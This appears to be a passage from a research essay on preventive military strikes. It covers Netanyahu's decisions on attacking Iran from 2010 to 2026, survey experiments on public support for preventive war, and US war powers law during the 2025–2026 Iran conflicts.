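Benjamin Netanyahu, who became prime minister for the second time in 2009, regarded an Iranian bomb as a threat to Israel's existence. Barak, who stayed on as defence minister, agreed. According to a 2012 report on Israeli television, the two men told the security chiefs in 2010 to put the armed forces on alert so that they could attack Iran at short notice.

The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the director of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, objected. Ashkenazi warned that such an alert could itself lead to war. Dagan considered the order illegal, because only the cabinet could take the country to war and the order had come from a smaller meeting of ministers. Barak later told his biographers that Ashkenazi had instead said the army did not yet have the capability. In 2011, Barak said, the new chief of staff, Benny Gantz, confirmed that it did, but two ministers in the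 inner group, Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, lost their nerve. An attack planned for 2012 would have coincided with a joint exercise with American forces, and Barak did not want to involve the United States against its will.

These accounts come from people defending their own reputations, but they agree that Netanyahu and Barak could not get the consent they needed. Dagan went further after he retired, and in May 2011 called an air attack on Iran the stupidest idea he had ever heard. Yuval Diskin, the former head of Israel's domestic security service, said the following year that he had no faith in Netanyahu's or Barak's judgement. Former security chiefs rarely say such things about a serving prime minister. Their statements made the political risk of a failed attack much greater, because Netanyahu could no longer have claimed that the professionals had advised it.

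The expected losses were also larger than in the earlier cases. Iran could fire missiles at Israel, and Hezbollah had tens of thousands of rockets just across the border. Barak tried to reassure the public by saying that fewer than 500 Israelis would die. President Obama opposed an attack. Israel's bombs could also do only limited damage to Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which is deep inside a mountain.

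Some Israeli and American officials thought Netanyahu was bluffing to get tougher sanctions on Iran. If he was, the security chiefs did not prevent a war, because he did not intend to start one. But Barak has always said that he and Netanyahu were serious, and ordering an alert in secret would have done little to support a bluff. Most likely, both men wanted to attack but were unwilling to do so against the advice of their commanders and the wishes of the United States.

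Netanyahu was fairly secure in these years. For a few weeks in 2012 his coalition held 94 of the 120 seats in the Knesset.

### Iran, June 2025 and February 2026

By 2025 Netanyahu was much weaker. He was on trial for bribery, fraud and breach of trust, which he denies, and many voters blamed him for failing to prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. His ultra-Orthodox partners were threatening to leave the coalition because they wanted to keep religious students exempt from military service. On 12 June 2025 the Knesset voted on a bill to dissolve itself, and the government survived by 61 votes to 53 after a last-minute deal. Israel attacked Iran early the next day.

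The attack relied on months of preparation, including weapons that agents had smuggled into Iran, although its timing looks suspicious. Netanyahu said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024. Israel had by then crippled Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences, and Iran lost its main Arab ally when Assad fell in December. Iran meanwhile had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs if it enriched it further. The government had also won the Knesset vote before the attack began, so it did not need a war to survive that week.

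This time Netanyahu had overcome every obstacle that held him back in 2012. The army and the Mossad supported the plan, as did the main opposition leaders, including Yair Lapid, Naftali Bennett and Gantz, who by then was a politician. President Trump did not stop Israel, and nine days after the Israeli attack began, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

A poll just after the ceasefire gave Likud more seats than before but put the coalition at 49, short of the 61 needed to govern. Much of Likud's gain came from its coalition partners. When Netanyahu next considered attacking Iran, he therefore had recent evidence that a successful war would not be enough to save his government.

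In February 2026 the United States and Iran were negotiating, and Netanyahu was increasingly alarmed that the talks might succeed. On 11 February he spent an hour in the White House Situation Room making the case for war to Trump. He predicted that bombing would destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks, that Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, and that renewed protests would bring down its government. Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden had all rejected similar proposals from him. Trump agreed, for reasons to do with American politics, and the two countries attacked on 28 February.

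Netanyahu had a personal interest in this war. An election was due by the end of October, and the war interrupted his trial. But he had wanted to attack Iran for more than a decade, whether or not his hold on office was secure. American participation also made war more attractive for Israel as a whole, because the United States had bombs that could reach targets deep underground and would share the burden of the fighting. The Israeli records are still closed, so nobody outside the government can say how much weight he gave to his own future.

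### The 2026 election

The war seemed to help Netanyahu at first. Some early polling put his approval at 62%, and commentators expected him to call a snap election, but he did not. By May, 57% of Jewish respondents to an Israel Democracy Institute survey thought he should not run.

Paz and van Veen (2026), in *Israel's 2026 elections*, coded 188 public statements by leading Israeli politicians between April and June. Netanyahu talked mostly about the wars with Iran and Hezbollah. His main rivals preferred to talk about the exemption of ultra-Orthodox men from the draft, the most common subject overall, with 30% of the statements against 19% for Iran. The opposition agreed that the war had been necessary, so it criticised the results rather than the decision. Many Israelis disliked the agreement that was supposed to end the fighting, because the United States and Iran had negotiated it without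 Israel. The consensus that the war had been necessary made it politically safer for Netanyahu to attack Iran, but it also gave voters who supported the war no particular reason to vote for him.

Israelis voted on 27 October. Likud remained the largest party with 27 seats, five fewer than in 2022, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Elections for the 26th Knesset*. The outgoing coalition's parties fell from 64 seats to 53, and the six lists opposed to Netanyahu's government won 67. Turnout was 78%, the highest since 1999. According to Al-Monitor's *Israel's Eisenkot says he can unseat Netanyahu after down-to-wire talks* (2026), Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff whose new party came second, said on 6 December that he had the votes to replace Netanyahu. The Knesset still had to approve his government.

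This result shows that two attacks on the country's most feared enemy, both with opposition support, were not enough to rescue an unpopular government. That should make future Israeli leaders less likely to attack for votes alone. The result does not prove that the war cost Netanyahu the election, because his coalition had been polling badly since October 2023, and its 53 seats were slightly more than the 49 it had in the June 2025 poll. It also does not rule out an electoral motive, since a leader can start a war expecting a benefit that never comes.

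### Political insecurity or threat and opportunity?

At first sight, the five decisions fit the idea that insecure leaders attack.

| Decision | Prime minister's position | Retaliation Israel had to fear | Washington | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Behind in the polls before an election | Little, since Iraq was busy fighting Iran | Had no warning | Attack |
| Syria, 2007 | Deeply unpopular | Possible war, less likely if Israel kept quiet | Declined to strike, then accepted the raid | Attack |
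| Iran, 2010–12 | Fairly secure | Iranian missiles and Hezbollah's full arsenal | Opposed | No attack |
| Iran, June 2025 | On trial, coalition in crisis | Iranian missiles, with Hezbollah much weaker | Allowed it, then joined in | Attack |
| Iran, February 2026 | On trial, election due within eight months | Iranian missiles, with Hezbollah much weaker | Joined from the first day | Attack |

All four attacks came under politically insecure prime ministers, and the one secure prime minister held back in 2010–12. But that was also when Israel had most to fear from retaliation and when Washington was most opposed, so the table alone is not enough to separate the two explanations.

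Netanyahu and Barak pushed for an attack on Iran when their jobs were fairly safe, so political insecurity was not needed to make them want one. Nor was it enough to produce an attack. Between 2019 and 2022, Israel held five elections, prosecutors indicted Netanyahu, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Netanyahu was prime minister for most of that time and had strong political reasons to want a dramatic success. Israel apparently sabotaged Iranian facilities in those years, but it did not bomb them.

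Political insecurity is also so common among Israeli prime ministers that it predicts little about when they will attack. The 2026 election was the first since 1988 to take place on schedule, because nearly every government in between fell or called an early vote. A prime minister who ordered an attack in almost any year would have had reason to worry about the next election.

Threat and opportunity explain more. Israel attacked when its leaders believed an enemy was making progress towards a bomb, expected to survive the retaliation, and faced a United States that either knew nothing or was unlikely to punish them severely. But leaders help create their own opportunities, which weakens this explanation. Trump's support in 2026 resulted partly from Netanyahu's lobbying, and a different prime minister might have let the negotiations continue.

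Domestic politics most clearly affected the details. It probably explains why Begin publicly claimed the Osirak raid and may have influenced his choice of June over July. The consent of ministers and security chiefs mattered more. Begin overruled the doubters in 1981 because he had a cabinet majority and a supportive chief of staff, while Netanyahu lacked the support of the army and a united inner cabinet in 2010 and 2011.

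## Does the public support preventive strikes?

Schweller's theory of democratic restraint depends on voters disliking preventive war. In surveys about hypothetical crises, between about a fifth and a half of respondents usually support a preventive strike. In polls about the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, more Americans opposed than supported them, but Republicans backed both by large margins.

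### How a survey experiment works

An ordinary poll measures how many people support a strike but reveals little about why. Someone who opposes bombing Iran may distrust the president, expect the bombing to fail or think it wrong. In a survey experiment, researchers give respondents a short account of a crisis and vary one detail, such as whether the target is a democracy. Because which of the two versions they read is random, the two groups should be alike in age, party and everything else. If one group is clearly more willing to attack, the changed detail is the likely reason. With 500 people in each group, though, a difference of less than about six percentage points could be luck.

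The method measures the effect of one detail well, but it is much worse at predicting how many people would support a real strike, because that depends on everything else in the story and on what politicians say about it.

### A country about to build a bomb

In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) studied why democracies rarely fight each other. They told adults in Britain and the United States about a country developing nuclear weapons and asked whether their own armed forces should attack its nuclear sites. They varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it was an ally and how much it traded with the respondent's country.

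In Britain, about a third of respondents supported attacking a non-democracy and about a fifth supported attacking a democracy. In the United States, just over half supported attacking a non-democracy and about two-fifths supported attacking a democracy. Describing the target as a democracy reduced support by roughly 13 percentage points in Britain and 11 in the United States.

Tomz and Weeks also found that respondents saw a democracy with nuclear weapons as less threatening and had stronger moral objections to attacking it. These two beliefs explained most of the effect, while expectations about the losses from a strike or its chance of failing explained little. This part of the study is less secure than the rest, because Tomz and Weeks randomised the type of regime but not the beliefs. A respondent who already disliked the idea of an attack may have called it immoral to justify opposing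 it.

The results support Schweller's premise that citizens of democracies have moral objections to preventive attacks, but those objections are selective. About half of the Americans were willing to bomb an autocracy that had not attacked anyone. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments have been selective in the same way.

Readers may also infer more from the word "democracy" than researchers intend. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that Americans tend to assume a democracy is a mostly white country, and that this assumption explains much of their reluctance to attack one. In their experiments, the effect came disproportionately from ethnocentric respondents, those who strongly favour their own group. If they are right, the original experiment partly measured racial attitudes. Any short scenario has the same problem, because readers fill in whatever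 the researchers leave out.

Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran a similar experiment in China. The scenario, translated in their appendix, describes a country that will have its first nuclear bomb within six months and has missiles that can reach China. Its motives are unclear, its other forces are half as strong as China's, and it has refused every request to stop. Respondents then say whether they would favour Chinese forces taking part in an attack on its nuclear sites.

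| Detail that varied | Support for an attack |
|---|---|
| Target is not a democracy / is a democracy | 38.8% / 32.9% |
| Target is not an ally / is an ally | 38.5% / 33.3% |
| Low trade with China / high trade | 36.1% / 35.6% |

A little over a third of the Chinese respondents supported a preventive strike, and the rest included people who answered "neither favor nor oppose". The effect of the target being a democracy was about half as large as in the British and American surveys, and may not be robust. Suong, Desposato and Gartzke (2020), in *How 'Democratic' is the Democratic Peace*, varied both the target's regime and whether the United Nations had authorised the use of force. After accounting for UN approval, they found that Chinese respondents did not seem to care whether the target was a democracy, although Brazilians did. UN approval mattered more than democracy in both countries.

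The risk of a wider war also affects Chinese opinion. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* describes an experiment in which reading about Russia's invasion made Chinese respondents slightly more willing to use force. Reading about the West's military response reduced support for invading Taiwan, while reading about economic sanctions made little difference. The dispute over Taiwan is about territory rather than prevention, but the result suggests many Chinese supporters of force would reconsider if they expected other powers to fight.

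### A preventive strike on North Korea

A country without nuclear weapons is a relatively easy target because it cannot retaliate with them. Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019), in *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea*, tested support for striking a country that has them. In February 2019, 3,000 Americans read an invented news article in which North Korea had resumed testing a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and officials in Washington were debating a large preventive airstrike. Six groups read different versions, with estimates of how many people would die.

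The researchers asked each person whether they would prefer to launch the strike, and then whether they would approve if the president ordered it anyway. In every version in which North Korea had only tested a missile, most respondents preferred not to strike.

The chance of success affected support the most. When it dropped from 90% to 50%, the share who preferred a strike fell from 41% to 23%. Provocation also mattered. In a version where North Korea had attacked an American ship and killed 46 sailors, 52% preferred a massive conventional strike in return.

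Several things that might be expected to matter had no clear effect:

- The use of nuclear weapons: 33% preferred a nuclear first strike, not significantly fewer than preferred a conventional one.
- The number of North Koreans killed: support did not fall significantly when the estimate rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million, nearly all of them civilians.
- The danger to American cities: support rose slightly, though not significantly, when the article said that North Korea might hit three of them.

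The last result is odd if voters are weighing their own losses, as Schweller assumes. With a 90% chance of success, adding the cities to the list of possible targets raised expected American deaths from about 1,400 to about 31,000, using the article's highest estimates, but support did not fall. Cutting the chance of success to 50% raised expected deaths to about 157,000, and support dropped by almost half. Perhaps the number of deaths only matters when it is very large. But Haworth and colleagues suggest that some people treat a 90% chance as a certainty, which would lead them to ignore what might happen if the strike failed. Respondents' comments fit this explanation, since several wrote as though the strike would simply remove the threat.

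If so, whoever supplies the estimate of success has a lot of influence over public support. Many respondents were optimistic when the article gave no estimate. A third thought that a conventional strike had at least a 75% chance of destroying all of North Korea's nuclear weapons. The American military had told Congress in 2017 that only a ground invasion could do that with certainty.

In every version, more people would approve of the strike than preferred it. When the nuclear strike would kill 15,000 North Koreans, 33% preferred it, but 50% would approve if the president ordered it. In a reply, 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) argued that alarming headlines had confused the two and hidden the reassuring result that most people did not want a war. That criticism is fair, but the approval figures are probably more useful for predicting war, because a president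 who already wants to attack only needs voters to accept it afterwards.

### Do politicians respond to opinion?

Public opinion can restrain leaders only if they take it into account. It is hard to tell from history whether they do, because a government that attacks with public support may have followed opinion, shaped it or happened to agree with it. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) avoided this problem in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* by running an experiment on politicians.

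Researchers wrote to current and former members of the Israeli parliament, and 87 replied, of whom 43% had been ministers or deputy ministers. In the scenario they were given, armed men cross from Lebanon through a tunnel to take hostages, and some escape back across the border. The security services disagree about whether to attack bases inside Lebanon. Half of the politicians read that more than 75% of voters wanted an attack, and the other half read that more than 75% opposed one. The politicians were more willing to use force when they read that the public supported it. They also expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political damage.

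This is good evidence that opinion can influence politicians, but the scenario made this more likely because the public was nearly united, citizens were demonstrating, and the experts were divided. The raid was also a response to an attack, so the study does not show how the same politicians would treat a preventive strike. Most of them had left parliament, and a former member risks nothing by following public opinion on a questionnaire.

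Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo also asked Israeli and American citizens to choose between hypothetical parties or candidates. Security policy influenced their choices as much as economic or religious policy, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. Voters can therefore affect decisions about war before a crisis begins by electing hawks or doves.

### The attacks on Iran

Ipsos began interviewing people immediately after the American strikes on Iran of 21 June 2025 and finished before Iran retaliated on 23 June (*Most Americans support immediately ending U.S. involvement in the conflict with Iran*, 2025). Fox News reported that 36% of respondents supported the strikes and 45% opposed them (*Trump angry with Israel, Iran as future of ceasefire remains unclear*, 2025). Quinnipiac University found that 42% of registered voters supported the strikes and 51% opposed them (*Voters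 51*, 2025).

Both polls showed a large gap between the parties that remained during the 2026 war. Marist Poll (2026) interviewed Americans in the first week of the war, and Good Morning America (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from late March.

| Poll | Support | Oppose | Republicans in support | Democrats opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2025 | 36% | 45% | 69% | Nearly 75% |
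| Quinnipiac, June 2025 | 42% | 51% | 81% | 75% |
| Marist, early March 2026 | 44% | 56% | 84% | 86% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, late March 2026 | 35% | 61% | 75% | 93% |

In June 2025, Republicans were 56 points more likely than Democrats to support the strikes in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. In Tomz and Weeks's experiment, whether the target was a democracy changed American support by only about 11 points. The comparison is rough because people aren't randomly assigned to parties, and Republicans may be more willing to use force whoever is president. But Haworth and colleagues found a similar political divide. When the strike on North Korea had only a 50% chance of success, 44% of Trump's supporters still preferred it, compared with 8% of everyone else.

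Survey experiments largely leave out party leaders. Respondents read a neutral article and answer before hearing any politician they trust praise or condemn the strike. In a real crisis, people hear mostly such statements, which political scientists call elite cues. Experiments without these cues may correctly show that people care about the chance of success but still be a poor guide to opinion in a real war, when the president's party insists that the strike worked and the opposition says that it failed.

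Poll results also depend on wording. Axios (2025) reported that support for the June strikes rose among Republicans, Democrats and independents when pollsters told them that the bombing had targeted only uranium enrichment. Support for one raid did not always extend to a longer campaign. According to The Jerusalem Post, 62% of Republicans backed further strikes, but they also favoured ending American involvement immediately by 42% to 40%. After the ceasefire, the University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll found that 30% of Americans thought the bombing had made an Iranian bomb less likely and 30% thought it had made one more likely (*Only 30% of Americans Say U.S. Attack on Iran Made It Less*, 2025).

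### Opinion after the first strike

Americans did not rally around their leader at the start of the 2026 war with Iran, although political scientists expect the public to do so when a war begins. On the first weekend, 27% approved of the strikes, 43% disapproved and 29% were unsure, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Jerusalem Post. By mid-March, 37% approved and 59% disapproved. Approval rose only because undecided people were making up their minds; among those with an opinion, about 39% approved in both polls. By late July, support was down to one in three, and The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* contrasted this with the opening months of other recent wars.

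One reason may be that people had already decided. Marist Poll found almost the same division in January, before the war, as in March. The war also failed to meet conditions that some people had set for supporting it. KSL's *Just 1 in 4 Americans say they back US strikes on Iran* reported that, on the first weekend, about half of respondents said they would be more likely to support the strikes if Iran gave up its nuclear programme. According to This Is Tucson, 45% said they would be less likely to support them if fuel prices rose. By May fuel was more expensive, and PBS News's *New poll shows growing number of Americans disapprove of Trump's handling* reported that 60% disapproved of the war. In July most Americans told CBS News (2026) that they expected the conflict to last for months or years more, though Republicans wanted to continue until Iran made further concessions.

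People can disapprove of how a president runs a war without opposing the decision to start it. *How Americans View the Iran War* (Institute for Global Affairs, 2026) gives the example of John Bolton, a former national security adviser who favours attacking Iran but disliked the way Trump did it. In this war the two opinions mostly coincided. In a March survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 59% of respondents said the original decision was wrong and 38% said it was right. Among Democrats, 88% thought the decision was wrong and 90% disapproved of Trump's handling of the war.

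Public opposition to the Iran war later became a demand to end it. By the end of July, two-thirds of Americans said the war had not been worthwhile, according to Ynet's *Americans turn against Iran war* (2026). After the midterm elections in November, 71% wanted Congress to pass a law ending it, as Lange reported in *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war* (2026). Polls available to Trump in January had shown similar opposition, but it did not prevent the war.

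The polls also offer a rough test of whether people support prevention itself. YouGov's *Americans think war with Iran will last months or more* (2026) found that in early March, 53% of Republicans, 17% of independents and 7% of Democrats thought Iran had posed an immediate threat. Yet at least 75% of Republicans supported the war in other polls that month. If these figures are comparable, more than a fifth of Republicans supported attacking a country they did not consider an immediate threat. Other Republicans may have decided the threat was immediate because their president had attacked.

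Israelis reacted very differently. In January 2026, 44% wanted Israel to join an American attack from the outset, and 50% wanted to join only if Iran attacked Israel first (The Media Line, *Israelis Split on Joining a US-Led Strike on Iran*, 2026). In the first week of the war, about 80% supported it (Jewish Insider, *Majority of Israelis think ending Iran war now undermines security*, 2026). The two polls asked different questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who had preferred to wait accepted the war once it began. At the end of April, 64% of Jewish Israelis thought that ending the war under the conditions at the time would do little or nothing for Israel's security.

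Israelis could support the war without trusting the prime minister. Early in the 2026 war, researchers at Reichman University found that 54% of Israelis thought personal considerations had played at least some part in Netanyahu's decision to start it, up from 49% in June 2025. In the same poll, 39% thought his reasons were mainly strategic. Voters who fear an enemy enough may support a war even if they suspect the leader's motives, so public support is a poor check on political bias.

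### Nobody has asked about AI

No pollster or political scientist appears to have published a survey in 2025 or 2026 on using force to stop a rival country's AI programme. Survey experiments about nuclear weapons are an imperfect substitute, because respondents read about a familiar weapon and were often told a date by which the enemy would have it. With advanced AI, people disagree about whether it would be dangerous at all, and nobody can say exactly when a rival would finish building it.

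The North Korean survey is a better guide than Tomz and Weeks's to public support for an American attack on China, because China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Most respondents in that survey preferred not to strike even when told that the attack had a 90% chance of success. A useful survey about AI would need to vary the chance of success, the likely retaliation, the president's party and the method of attack, since people who reject a missile strike on a data centre might accept sabotage that kills nobody.

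## Who can order an American preventive strike, and what happened over Iran?

An American president can in practice order a preventive strike alone. President Trump started a war with Iran at the end of February 2026, though most Americans already opposed one in January. He needed neither a vote in Congress nor his cabinet's consent, whereas Menachem Begin had to win a majority of his ministers before he could bomb Osirak. The law affects the size and length of the fighting more than the decision to begin it.

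### The president's claim to act alone

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. It does not specify what military action a president may take without a declaration of war, and federal courts have mostly refused to decide the question. As Anderson (2026) explains in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, this usually leaves it to the executive branch's own lawyers. The most important of them work in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose advice binds the rest of the executive branch.

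Under the OLC's test, the president may use force without Congress if two conditions hold:

1. The action serves a sufficiently important national interest.
2. Its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense.

The first condition excludes very little. The law professor Ashley Deeks told a seminar at Brookings, a Washington think tank, that the list of recognised interests has grown too long for the condition to matter much. The OLC's 2002 opinion on Iraq shows how easily a preventive strike can qualify. Under that opinion, the president could order an attack to destroy Iraq's weapons of mass destruction if he concluded that their development "might endanger our national security". Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the office, quotes the passage in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*. The opinion is still in force, and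 the passage does not require that Iraq be about to attack.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* traces the second condition to a 1994 opinion about Haiti. Lawyers applying it consider whether ground troops will take part, how many people may die, how long the fighting may last and whether it could escalate. In 2011, when President Obama bombed Libya, the OLC held that only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" would count as war, typically ones that put American personnel at significant risk for a long time.

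The OLC applied the test even more loosely in December 2025, when it assessed a plan to seize Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The operation involved ground troops and more than 150 aircraft. The OLC thought even the loss of the whole strike force would probably not amount to a war in the constitutional sense, and compared such a loss with the 40,934 casualties that it said the United States had suffered in Vietnam.

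Anderson objects that this reduces the test to the danger facing American troops. A president could then attack almost any weaker country without Congress's approval by relying on air power or special forces, no matter how many foreigners died. The test is strictest when the enemy can kill many Americans, but voters and fear of defeat already discourage an attack in those cases.

Goldsmith knows of no case in which the OLC used this test to deny a president authority, and every opinion that mentions the limit approves the use of force. The test may have slightly more influence than this record suggests, since a plan that lawyers discouraged in private would leave no published opinion.

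### The 60-day clock

Congress tried to regain some control with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which it passed over President Nixon's veto. The resolution requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end their involvement within 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress authorises it.

Lawyers disagree about whether a president needs permission from Congress for the first 60 days of hostilities. The OLC reads the resolution as Congress's acceptance that presidents can begin hostilities on their own. Tess Bridgeman, a legal adviser to the National Security Council under Obama, told congressional staff in May 2026 that the 60-day deadline is a backstop for cases in which the president has already failed to ask permission, according to Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*. Presidents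 have acted on the OLC's reading.

Section 5(c) of the resolution also let Congress stop a war early by ordering a withdrawal through a concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers but never goes to the president to sign or veto. Ten years later, in the deportation case *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a single chamber of Congress overrule the attorney general. It held that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution skips the last step, so the executive branch does not regard an order under section 5(c) as binding.

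A joint resolution would have the force of law, but the president can veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 was designed to let simple majorities in Congress end a war, but since *Chadha*, a president can continue one with the support of 34 senators.

Anderson (2026) argues in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that concurrent resolutions may still have some legal effect. Courts defer least to a president who acts against the expressed will of Congress, so a resolution could help someone who sued. But the person suing would first have to show a personal injury, and individual members of Congress almost certainly cannot. The experts at the Brookings session thought a service member would have the strongest case.

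### Covert action and cyber operations

A president can also attack a weapons programme in secret. A 1991 statute defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad while the American government's role stays hidden. The president must sign a written finding that the operation supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. He must normally inform the intelligence committees of both chambers before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees, eight people in all. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees in a timely fashion and explain the delay.

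None of these legislators has a vote on the operation. They can object in private or try to cut its funding later, but they cannot easily appeal to the public, because the finding is classified. A finding cannot authorise anything that the Constitution or a federal statute forbids.

Military cyber operations are usually exempt from even this procedure. The covert-action statute excludes "traditional military activities", and in 2018 Congress added clandestine military operations in cyberspace to that category, so the armed forces can carry them out without a presidential finding. The defense secretary must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of a sensitive operation. The 60-day clock probably does not apply to a cyber attack alone, because executive-branch lawyers tend to understand hostilities as an exchange of fire.

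The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Security researchers and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility. Secret sabotage like this has the same preventive motive as an air strike, but the public and most of Congress have no chance to oppose it.

### The strikes of June 2025

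On 21 June 2025, the United States joined Israel's bombing of Iran by attacking three nuclear sites. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Flawed War Powers Report on Iran* calls this the first direct American military attack on Iranian territory. B-2 bombers flew from Missouri and dropped 30,000-pound bombs that the United States had never before used in combat. Trump then pressed Israel to accept a ceasefire.

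This was a preventive strike in the strict sense, because Trump was trying to destroy a capability. He said in his 48-hour report that he had acted to defend Israel "by eliminating Iran's nuclear program" (quoted in Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack*). The operation ended once he believed he had done so.

Executive-branch lawyers could easily approve the American strike on Iran. Anderson (2025), in *The Law of Going to War With Iran*, predicted the day before the strike that they would probably think Trump had the authority to order one. He considered a limited air strike much easier to reconcile with their past legal opinions than a campaign to bring down a government.

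### The attack of 28 February 2026

Eight months later, Trump ordered the larger kind of operation. The United States had assembled one of its biggest forces in the region in recent memory while negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme. Trump decided that the talks had reached an impasse, although the mediating countries reported progress. One of the first strikes, on 28 February, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and more than 40 senior security officials.

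The official reasons changed several times:

- In his first statement, Trump said he was "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime", and stressed its attempts to revive its nuclear and missile programmes.
- In the war powers report of 2 March, the administration listed the protection of American forces, the homeland, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and allies including Israel.
- Senior officials then said Iran had planned to hit American targets in the region if Israel attacked, and that this was the imminent threat.
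- On 21 April, the State Department published an opinion by its legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, who argued that the United States was already in an armed conflict with Iran.

Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026) reports that Rubinstein traced Iranian attacks on American interests back to 1979 and wrote that a conflict that has not ended "must be ongoing". As the title indicates, he also relied on a request from Israel. The argument is convenient because a state already at war does not need to show that each new attack responds to an imminent threat. But if every hostile act since 1979 is part of one continuous war, almost any future strike on Iran would count as part of it too, and the question of who started the fighting in 2026 would no longer arise.

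His opinion appeared almost two months into the war, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*. It addressed international law, not whether the president needed Congress's approval. In June, dozens of Democratic senators demanded that the administration release its legal justification for the war, including its claim that the fighting had already ended, according to Alaska Native News' *Senate Dems Demand Release of Legal Opinion Behind Trump Lie* (2026). The administration does not appear to have published that justification by early December.

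### Preventive, pre-emptive or diversionary?

The weakest reading is that the war was pre-emptive. American intelligence agencies had reportedly judged that Iran had not decided to resume work on a bomb, and Washington and Israel had both described its programmes as badly damaged after June 2025. The only specific attack that officials said they expected was Iran's response to an Israeli one. Even if they sincerely feared retaliation, the United States was planning the war with Israel and could have tried to stop Israel from attacking, as earlier presidents had. If expected retaliation made a war pre-emptive, any two allies could justify an attack by citing the victim's likely response.

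A preventive motive fits better, because Iran was weaker than it had been for years and unusually easy to attack, and American leaders could reasonably expect both to change once it rebuilt.

The attempt to bring down the government is also consistent with a preventive motive. The 2025 strikes had destroyed facilities but not removed the people who could order new ones. If Iranian leaders could not credibly promise not to rebuild, Washington could solve the problem permanently only by removing them. But some officials may have wanted to overthrow an old enemy and found the nuclear programme a useful argument. Either motive would lead to much the same public statements and choice of targets. Private records may eventually make it possible to tell the two apart, but for now the war is best described as largely preventive, with regime change as either its method or a second aim.

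On the diversionary reading, Trump attacked to distract voters or rally them behind him. *Trump's Iran Strike Shows the Urgent Need for Congress to Claw Back*, published in the American political magazine *The UnPopulist* after the 2025 strikes, raised this danger, though the commentator doubted that diversion explained those strikes. There is little evidence for it in 2026 either. A president hoping to rally the country would normally spend some weeks warning it about the enemy, but Trump gave very little public explanation before the attack. Polls already showed that most people opposed attacking Iran, and a war in the Gulf was likely to raise fuel prices in an election year. He may still have expected a quick victory to change their minds, especially after American forces captured Maduro in January with few losses.

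American politics made it easier for Trump to agree to Netanyahu's proposal. Republican voters supported attacking Iran, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and executive branch lawyers had a legal argument ready. These conditions help explain why he could go to war when he wanted to, but they do not show that he did so for domestic political reasons.

### How the clock stopped and restarted

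The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April, after 38 days of fighting. The 60-day limit, counted from the report of 2 March, expired on 1 May. That day Trump told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", but he made clear that Iran remained a threat (PBS News, *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*, 2026). His defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already suggested that a ceasefire could pause or stop the 60-day count.

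The American navy was still blockading Iran. At the Brookings session, the former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane said that the Supreme Court had treated a blockade as an act of war in the *Prize Cases*, which arose from the Civil War. Bridgeman argued that the clock had never stopped, because Congress meant "hostilities" to include confrontations in which fighting could break out at any moment. Their reading seems much closer to the purpose of the law, but no court had ruled, and the administration followed its own reading.

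In July Trump resumed the bombing and notified Congress. He claimed that this was a new conflict with a new 60-day limit, according to *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* (Office of Rep. Larson, 2026). If he is right, a president can fight for up to 60 days, stop, and begin again without ever needing Congress's approval. Even the new period would have run out in September, but the administration was still pursuing the war in late November.

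### Congress votes to end the war

Members of both parties had planned to force votes on Iran before the attack, but Trump struck a few days before they could take place. By 19 November, Congress had voted on war powers over Iran 21 times, six times in the House and 15 in the Senate. These were the closest or most important results:

| Date | Chamber | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Senate | 50–47 | Moved a joint resolution out of committee |
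| 3 June | House | 215–208 | Adopted a concurrent resolution |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | Adopted the House's resolution |
| 23 July | House | 214–208 | Adopted another concurrent resolution |
| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | Rejected a resolution |
| 19 November | Senate | 48–51 | Rejected a resolution that the House had passed |

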